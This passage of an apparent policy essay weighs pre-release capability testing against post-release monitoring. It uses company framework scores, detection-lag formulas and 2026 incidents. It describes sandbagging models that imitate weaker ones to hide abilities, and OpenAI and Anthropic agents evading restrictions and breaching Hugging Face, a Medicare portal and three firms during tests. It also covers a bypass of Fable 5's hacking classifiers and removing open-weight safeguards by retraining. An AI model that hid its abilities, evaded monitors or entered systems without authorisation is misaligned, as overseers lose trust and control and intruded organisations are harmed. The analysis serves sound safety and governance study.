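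Google makes an exception for AI research, where its testers have a natural advantage. Its own engineers use the models to speed up their work, so their actual progress is evidence of what a model can do. Google has no comparable group of employees seriously trying to make weapons, so its testers have to create their advantage in that field deliberately.

Testers also have to find out whether the advantage is real. One way is to run a positive control, applying their methods to a model known to have the ability and recording how often they draw it out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that the control may not be a good stand-in for the new model. Testers must also estimate how often their methods would wrongly flag an acceptable model, which is even harder.

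### How companies justify their elicitation effort

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, provide a way to compare what developers commit to. They scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion run from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers split the initial scoring by subject, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

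One criterion is whether a company justifies its claim that its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match those of potential attackers. Another, the closest to the elicitation margin, is how the company allows for improvements after training, such as better software around the model, or how large a margin it keeps for them. The table also includes the score for finding and responding to new kinds of risk after release.

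| Company | Matching attackers' elicitation | Allowing for later improvements | Finding new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 5% |
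| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic listed software, retraining and expert prompting as methods available to a realistic attacker, but gave no figures, such as how much computation its testers use for retraining. Five companies offered no justification.

Companies do worse at allowing for later improvements. None scores above 50%, and seven score 10% or less. Anthropic included headroom in its framework for the possibility that someone would modify or steal the model in the months after testing, but called these effects very difficult to estimate. OpenAI scored 0% on a separate criterion for repeated testing at regular intervals. A company can therefore describe its initial elicitation well without making clear how long the result remains valid.

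These scores weaken the inability arguments that companies make today, but they don't support the case for monitoring, since nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on finding previously unidentified risks after release. A low score on that criterion does not mean that a company fails to detect ordinary misuse.

The assessment covers published commitments, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires. A high score shows that the company has described a process, but Stelling and colleagues did not judge whether the process works. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores refer to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Google has since published a new version too.

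### Danger before public release

Monitoring that begins at public release can miss dangers that arise earlier. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in January 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways in which an unreleased model could cause harm:

- Someone could steal the model and use it outside the developer's control.
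- Employees could misuse it.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other machines.

METR criticized safety policies that focus on testing a model just before release. It considers such tests probably necessary, but too late for a model that employees already use widely. It therefore asked developers to forecast the abilities of future models and to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. By the same reasoning, a testing margin should also be in place before widespread internal use, which may begin months before the public launch.

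METR's argument applies more strongly to monitoring that starts only with the first customers. Theft is the clearest case, because the developer can't monitor a stolen copy that a thief runs on private machines. But METR also asked for better monitoring inside companies, and OpenAI discovered that its long-running model evaded restrictions by monitoring internal use. The argument is a reason to do both testing and monitoring earlier.

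Developers have since given outsiders more access at that stage. For a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents working inside these companies, mainly the risk that the agents pursue goals of their own.

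METR's *June 2026 progress report* concludes that repeatedly assessing a whole company looks "much more promising" for judging this risk than assessing one model at its public release. That conclusion does not necessarily apply to misuse by customers, which depends more on who gets access to a particular model.

Rules have changed more unevenly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. Google requires safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level for external release. It extends this requirement to internal use only when the use is high-risk and the model has reached a critical level in AI research. Google applies separate security measures against theft.

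The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that a developer's own use of AI agents can harm another company. Monitoring customers would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was using the agents itself.

### Whether more testing can settle the question

Defenders of monitoring can reply that testing cannot prove what users will be unable to do later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, also concludes that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. Some error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which suggests that some harms appear only in use.

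The review also describes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Researchers have observed this in experiments. A larger testing budget may not solve the problem, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a mathematical model of evaluation to explain why. An evaluator can tell a weak model from a stronger one only by differences in their behaviour. A more capable model that perceives all the same differences can copy the weak model's behaviour exactly, including its mistakes. Trying harder to elicit its abilities may then produce only more imitation. The paper concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

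Changing the method of evaluation can help. The paper predicts, for example, that small random changes to a model's parameters will move a concealing model back towards its true performance, though less so on tasks that need more layers of processing. A developer can make such changes to its own model, but customers of a hosted model cannot, so this could become another advantage for testers. This is still a prediction, and the mathematical result shows what concealment could achieve in principle, not how often current models conceal anything.

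If a test result is only a lower bound on a model's abilities, the developer needs a margin wide enough to allow for the abilities it failed to find. The EU's Code of Practice lists under-elicitation among the errors that a safety margin must cover. Even Riegler and colleagues, who argue that the developer cannot bear the whole responsibility, accept that restricting access is "a rational hedge" when the developer can't tell how much others will elicit from the model.

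The same limits mean that more testing may not be enough. A wider margin can make up for a moderate underestimate, but a model that hides its ability could be above the threshold even when its test results fall well below it. A developer with reason to suspect this should stop arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability and rely on safeguards suited to a dangerous model. Monitoring does not solve this problem either, because a model or an attacker that evades the tests may also evade the monitors.

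Settling capability before release can only mean reducing the chance of a dangerous mistake to an acceptable level, since nobody can prove that a mistake is impossible. Defenders of monitoring can accept this and still dispute how much of the remaining risk developers can deal with after release. That depends on whether a developer can notice dangerous use and respond before harm occurs, and whether it can still take the ability away from those who would misuse it. Because most releases will produce no visible catastrophe, it also depends on how far the absence of one is evidence that the margin was wide enough.

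## Whether the warning comes before the harm

A warning comes early enough if it leaves time for a countermeasure to take effect before the harm occurs. The time from the first dangerous use of a model until the developer notices it is the detection lag, and the time from then until the countermeasure takes effect is the response lag. Together, the two lags must be shorter than the time from that first use to the harm.

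Within those lags, a trace of the dangerous use has to reach the developer's records, someone has to recognise what it means, someone then has to decide what to do, and the countermeasure has to work. A long delay at any of these stages can be enough for the harm to come first.

### What causes delay at each stage

The developer of a hosted model can record how people use it, but the records may be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a platform gave virologists access to Anthropic's model, Claude, from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform used a service that retains no data, which hid the content of the requests. In another, a political hacker took access keys that paying customers had left exposed, so the attacks blended in with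 the customers' own traffic.

Sometimes the developer is not monitoring at all, as with the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for relying on monitoring to make up for a thin margin, because a developer that uses its capability tests to decide how closely to watch each model will give the least scrutiny to the models it has most underestimated.

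Even when the records contain a trace of misuse, someone has to recognise it. A request about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher, and attackers can divide a job into tasks that each look harmless. They may also use different AI models at different points in an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, in which case no single developer sees the whole operation.

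False alarms add to the delay. Suppose a company has a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers, and its monitor flags all ten along with 0.1% of everyone else. That makes about 1,010 flagged accounts, 99% of which belong to innocent users. If the staff can investigate 50 a day, they need about 20 days to get through the list, and the average flagged account waits about ten.

Deciding how to act on a warning takes longer when the evidence is unclear, the response is expensive or nobody has settled who needs to know. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Few employees would order such measures on a first suspicion. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a case in which OpenAI's agents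 wrote to several internet sites. Reuters had reported that the company knew about it for weeks and did not disclose it. OpenAI responded that the field had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

The countermeasure may also fail, so the response lag can continue after the developer closes the first account. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts linked to the virology platform and worked with partners to take down the relays the platform used. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

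### The race as a formula

Let L be the total lag, from first dangerous use to effective countermeasure, and X the time to harm. Harm comes first if X is less than L. Suppose that the two are independent and exponentially distributed, with means l and h. An exponential distribution describes waiting for an event that is equally likely to happen on any day, however long one has already waited. The probability that harm comes first is then

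P(X < L) = ∫₀^∞ (1/h)e^(−x/h) · e^(−x/l) dx = l/(l + h).

The first factor in the integral is the probability density of harm at time x, and the second is the chance that the developer has not stopped the misuse by then.

If the average lag is 10 days and the average time to harm is 60 days, harm comes first in 10/70 of cases, or 14%. If the average time to harm is only 2 days, harm comes first in 10/12 of cases, or 83%, even though the monitoring team works at the same speed.

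The formula also gives s, the probability in the earlier release calculation that the developer restricts the model before the harm. Under these assumptions, s = h/(l + h). In that example, release broke even when monitoring prevented 62% of the harms. To break even, the average lag can therefore be at most 37 days if the harm takes 60 days on average, and at most 29 hours if it takes 2 days. When the harm was a hundred times larger, monitoring had to prevent more than 99.6% of the harms, which requires an average lag under 5.5 hours even if the harm takes 60 days on average.

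### What the formula leaves out

The 5.5-hour limit is so strict because an exponential distribution allows some harms to happen almost at once, even when the average is 60 days. Many projects, however, have a minimum duration. If the harm always takes exactly 60 days and the lag is still exponential, the average lag can be almost 11 days and the developer will still prevent 99.6% of cases. With an average lag of 10 days, the chance that harm comes first falls from 14% to about 0.25%. The assumption matters much less for fast harms: if the harm always takes exactly 2 days, the chance with the same lag is 82%, almost the same as under an exponential distribution.

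The average lag can also be short even when a few lags are very long. Suppose the developer stops nine in ten cases after an average of 4 days, and the tenth, which involves a more careful attacker, after an average of 64 days. The overall average is still 10 days, but if the harm takes exactly 60 days, the developer is now too late in about 4% of cases instead of 0.25%. Nearly all of these cases involve the careful attackers.

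Lag and time to harm are also unlikely to be independent, since skilled attackers may both hide better and work faster. Suppose half the attackers are clumsy, with an average lag of 2 days and an average time to harm of 100 days, and half are skilled, with averages of 18 and 20 days. The overall averages are still 10 and 60 days, but harm comes before the warning in 25% of cases rather than 14%.

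The formula also treats harm as a single event, so it doesn't count the benefit of stopping a long campaign of theft halfway through. And it overstates the value of monitoring by assuming that the developer eventually notices every dangerous use.

The formula may be too pessimistic in another respect, because a warning can arrive before the first dangerous use. Anthropic discovered the virology platform after a classifier, an automated filter, blocked a request for help with a grant application. Public demonstrations can also give warning. In the running example, if a user publicly shows the model completing a 7-hour task and task length grows by 5% a month, the developer has almost three months before the model reaches the 8-hour threshold. There is only that much time if the growth is gradual. A new tool that raised task length by 20% would take it from 7 hours to 8.4 in one step.

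### How long customers' misuse has lasted

The best-documented case is an espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

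Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, notified affected organisations and closed accounts as it identified them, so some were closed before the ten days were up.

Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so the detection lag is unknown. The group had claimed to be testing its clients' defences, and Anthropic says this kept it unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign. The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. This is more reassuring about large campaigns than about small ones, because an attacker with a single target might have finished before the activity stood out.

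Individual steps took much less time than the response. In Anthropic's examples, the model needed one to four hours to find a weakness and gain a foothold, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its continuing access to other teams. Closing the group's accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three more cases in enough detail to compare. The two biological cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

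| Case | Start or duration | Detection | Accounts closed | Reached by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Start not published | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | About 30 targets, a handful entered |
| GTG-50029, political hacker | Spring 2026, lasting a month | Date not published | Date not published | 42 targets, at least 14 entered |
| Virology platform | Start not published | May 2026 | May 2026, but access resumed within days | Dozens of researchers served |
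| Bird flu researcher | Several weeks of use | May 2026 | Date not published | Thousands of messages, research plan at an early stage |

None of the four cases has both a published start date and a published detection date, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the exact detection lag. The durations suggest a lag of weeks rather than hours. Within a month, the political hacker, apparently working alone, entered a third of the targets and took records that included those of political party donors and members.

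The table contains only cases that Anthropic detected, so it understates typical lags. Anthropic's larger analysis of 832 accounts that it closed for violating its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 has the same limitation. Misuse that began in January and continues undetected has a long lag but does not appear in either source.

Counting only the cases that were discovered quickly can make the average lag look much shorter than it is. If the true average from first use to discovery is 60 days, a sample limited to cases discovered within 90 days will average about 34 days. Companies also publish the notable cases and leave out most of the attempts that their filters block at once. The sample is therefore a poor guide to ordinary misuse, but a margin has to protect against the attackers who get past the filters.

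### How long developers took to notice their own systems

Three incidents in 2026 provide better dates. They involved AI agents that developers were training or testing themselves, so they are evidence of how well developers knew what their own systems were doing, but only indirect evidence about customers.

OpenAI published a detailed chronology of the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by Claude in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* gives the dates of Anthropic's review.

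| Incident | Unauthorised access | Developer recognised it | Organisation told | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July; cause identified 20 July | 20 July | Agents obtained internal credentials and four private code repositories |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Agent read non-public data; OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records |
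| Anthropic's tests | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July | Models gained access to the systems of three organisations |

In the Hugging Face case, the attack lasted two days, but OpenAI took eight days from its start to notice suspicious activity. This is close to the example with a 10-day lag and a 2-day harm. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it.

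OpenAI had received warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity. Staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

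OpenAI took 54 days from the team's observation in May to recognise how serious the agents' behaviour was. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. More data might not have helped, because staff had investigated the alerts but not understood their significance.

Even after the attack became public, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents had carried it out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it that day. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked for help in revoking some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison's chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

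The Medicare incident shows how delays can occur at every stage of a response. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after the agent entered the portal by the Australian calendar. OpenAI told the Australian government another 29 days later. Its email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency that runs Medicare confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

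OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It has since extended that review back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that reviewing possible incidents costs more than $500,000 a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information, and he agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

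The agent had retrieved the data on the first morning, so a faster response could not have prevented the retrieval, but it could have fixed the weakness before someone with worse intentions found it.

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, came from starting its search late. The earliest of its three incidents dates from April, but the company began looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It suspended its cyber evaluations the same day and had found all three incidents by the next. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to warn it either, since two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

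These lags may be longer than those for customer misuse. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the hacking tests, and it says the protections in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. In other respects the developers had an easier task than they would with customers, because they controlled the accounts, kept the records, and did not have to protect customers' privacy or deal with people using stolen identities.

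OpenAI has tried to shorten the first part of the delay with new monitoring that, according to The Next Web, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That would be much shorter than eight days, but it covers only the time until the alert. If harm takes two days on average and staff take an average of four days to understand the alert and stop the activity, the formula still gives a 67% chance that the harm comes first. If staff take six hours on average, the chance falls to 12%.

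### How quickly harm follows in different fields

Computer intrusions leave the least time for a warning before the harm. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another attack, they used one stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A different group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

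Some intrusions take longer. Spies may stay in a network for weeks, and a criminal may need time to sell stolen data or collect a ransom. A developer that intervenes during that time can limit the damage, although the victim has already lost control of the data.

Influence campaigns can take even longer to cause harm, because they need an audience. Anthropic closed an account behind a network of about 70 fake news sites whose operators had registered the domains in mid-2025. By the time the account was closed, the operators had published at least 8,913 articles, but few real readers seem to have paid attention. Anthropic therefore acted after publication began but apparently before the campaign had much public influence. Campaigns with an existing audience can reach people sooner. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that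 already had listeners, so its stories could go on air the same day.

Biological weapons work would normally take months, because a person with a plan still has to obtain organisms or other materials, grow the organisms, and test the result. Any of these steps can fail and need repeating. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the research was still at an early stage when the company discovered it.

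Physical work can also leave traces outside the developer's records, such as orders for materials, equipment in an unexpected place, or an infection among the people doing the work. Others may notice these even if the developer has missed the activity. Such traces are less useful against an established laboratory, which has ordinary reasons to buy the same materials. One of the grant applications in Anthropic's report came from a state-associated laboratory that described having access to high-containment facilities.

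### Whether slow harms favour monitoring

A developer that relies on monitoring has to restrict the model before the attacker has gotten all the necessary help from it, which may be long before the attack. Even if a biological attack takes months and a computer intrusion takes hours, the developer can't necessarily rely more on monitoring in biology, because the attacker may need the model for only a small part of those months.

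If the developer's only countermeasure is to withdraw access, the formula should use a instead of h, where a is the average time from the first dangerous use until the attacker has received the last essential help. With an average lag of 10 days and an attack 60 days away, the original formula gave a 14% chance of failure. If the attacker has all the essential help after an average of one day, the chance rises to 10/11, or 91%.

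One case in Anthropic's report suggests how little warning there can be. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic did not treat it as a weapon plan. Still, a customer can evidently plan months of laboratory work in one sitting, and will already have a copy of the plan by the time a developer reviews the conversation.

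Other projects need the model repeatedly. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Each return gives the developer another chance to detect the project and makes a later loss of access a bigger setback for the group. Anthropic closed the group's accounts, but the group had also built simulation tools that work offline without Claude, so it kept part of the benefit.

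Monitoring is therefore probably more useful against novices than against experts. Someone with little laboratory experience may need help every time an experiment fails, perhaps for weeks, while an expert may need one good answer to a difficult design problem. Inability arguments in biology often concern novices, so a developer has some reason to expect that an attacker would keep using the model. That reason is weaker if the attacker can take later questions to another model. The developers of the virology platform, for example, added a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

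A slow harm also gives the developer time to warn the authorities, who can try to stop the physical work. This does not depend on access to the model. The deadline is then the harm itself, but the lag must include the time the authorities need to investigate. If the developer takes 10 days on average and the authorities another 20, the average lag is 30 days. When the harm takes 60 days on average, the original formula gives a 33% chance that it comes first.

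The authorities also need to know whom to look for. The reseller behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers through an account with a randomly generated email address. A developer can close such an account in minutes without learning who received the answers. If the developer cannot identify the person, or the authorities cannot act, the months before an attack do little to justify a thinner margin.

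## What can be undone after a warning

A developer that acts on a warning can mostly change only what happens from then on. By that time, four things may have spread beyond its control:

- particular outputs, such as a laboratory protocol or an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in);
- know-how that people have learned from the model;
- capability that someone has copied into another model by training it on the first one's answers;
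- the weights, which are the parameters that make up the model itself.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops it from producing anything new, but has a different effect on each of these.

### Outputs and know-how

A developer that finds a dangerous output in its records can do more about a software exploit than about a protocol for growing a pathogen, provided that it tells the people who can repair the flaw. Once the software's maker repairs it, even an exploit that has already spread stops working on every computer that installs the update. A pathogen protocol keeps working for anyone who has the materials, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

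Know-how usually spreads more slowly than a document, because copying a file takes seconds and learning a skill takes practice. Withdrawing the model most hinders attackers who are still learning, and people who have not yet started cannot learn from it at all. Someone who has already mastered the work loses little and can teach others. Tools that the model has helped to write also keep working after withdrawal, like the simulation software that the rocket builders in Yemen could run offline.

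### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy a model's abilities by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to give similar ones, which researchers call distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its owner can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or logs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 such accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These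 figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

Closing the accounts of someone copying a model, or withdrawing the model, stops them from collecting more of its answers. But they keep the answers they already have and can train on them again when better methods appear.

It is less clear how much dangerous ability a model gains by training on another model's answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested this on a small scale. The researchers had a precursor of o3, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, solve hacking exercises, then trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss on the successful solutions. The training brought no improvement. But the solutions came from fewer than 264 exercises, so the result is weak evidence about a campaign with millions of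 exchanges.

Copying is a particular problem for inability arguments, because a developer that believes its model lacks a dangerous ability has little reason to filter answers in that field. If the developer is wrong, people copying the model can collect dangerous answers along with the rest. Filtering those answers from the start would keep them from copiers too.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

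In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its two most capable models three days after releasing them, which is the clearest test so far of withdrawing a model.

Anthropic had given selected partners a preview of an earlier Mythos model in April. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

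On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic accepted that the underlying model was dangerous and relied on the safeguards, rather than arguing that the model was incapable of dangerous hacking.

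Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day. Its other models stayed available.

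Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Using their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix it. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) also names Amazon as the source of the report.

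The government gave broader reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. He also confirmed that there had been no review across government departments and said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

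Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. It tested other models on the same flaws and found that several less capable models could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The government's side is difficult to check. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

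Riegler and colleagues see this as a dispute about measurement, because there was no agreed way to state how much the bypass added to what other public models could already do. Their own experiment shows that a count of successful bypasses can be misleading. When they ran 225 automated attacks on an older Claude model, an AI judge rated 40% successful, but a human reviewer found no usable harmful content in any of the answers. A high count can also reflect a real problem, since the same reviewer found such content in 46% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

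Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong."

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the export controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

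The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even one with very many users. The developer can also restore it, so a mistaken withdrawal need not be permanent. This supports the option argument for release.

The Fable 5 shutdown isn't evidence that monitoring can find a capability that tests had missed. Researchers at another company found the bypass, the government ordered the shutdown, and the two sides never agreed on whether the bypass revealed anything dangerous. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model before its release and approved the launch.

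This case also doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a model voluntarily. Anthropic complied, but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. It argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic may well have been right about this bypass. But when withdrawing a model would anger that many customers, a developer has a strong reason to treat an ambiguous warning as minor, which makes monitoring less likely to lead to action in time.

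Governments may not have this power either. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export control in three earlier opinions, and that one of Anthropic's customers had already sued to overturn the directive.

Since the episode, Anthropic and several partners have been drafting a scale to rate the severity of such bypasses. It rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker needs to use it and how easily others could find it. A bypass scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time. An agreed scale could shorten the argument after the next warning, but Anthropic's draft is about failed safeguards and does not cover models that turn out to be more capable than their tests suggested.

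A developer can often respond without shutting a model down. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI could not take back.

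### Why nobody can recall open weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run the model without the developer. The developer can remove the file from its own page, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them. It can publish a safer version, but this protects only the people who install it. It cannot ban an attacker who runs the model on a private machine, because there is no account to ban. Users can also delete any filters that come with the model, because these are separate software.

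Refusals are part of the model itself, but users can train them away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough. Attackers can prompt the model to write these examples. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge more thoroughly with techniques called unlearning, but researchers have broken the best of these by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

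One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, including people who don't know how to modify a model. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models adapted specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Although the problem is well known, the developers of the original models still have no way to retrieve the modified versions.

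The developer also loses most of its field indicators. Without logs, it has to rely on indirect signs, such as modified versions on public websites or patterns of misuse in similar hosted models. Even if it sees a convincing demonstration that its model has passed the threshold, it cannot restrict access.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and technical skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from them. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when these companies drop it. Defenders can also download the weights to find and repair flaws in their own systems. These factors can reduce the harm, but a determined attacker with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can keep using the model.

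*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights addresses only part of the problem. Many companies let customers retrain hosted models, and in one experiment researchers removed the safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 by retraining them. But a company that hosts a retrained model still runs it on its own servers, so it can close the retraining service and switch off every modified version.

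Open weights may even weaken the safeguards of hosted models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones, and that these flaws would be harder to find through a monitored service.

### The margin an open-weight release needs

The condition G(t) < T − M has to hold for a hosted model only until the developer restricts access, but for an open-weight model it has to hold for as long as the capability threshold T marks a real danger. The elicitation gap G(t) is also likely to grow faster for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it on whatever data they like as well as improve their prompts and tools.

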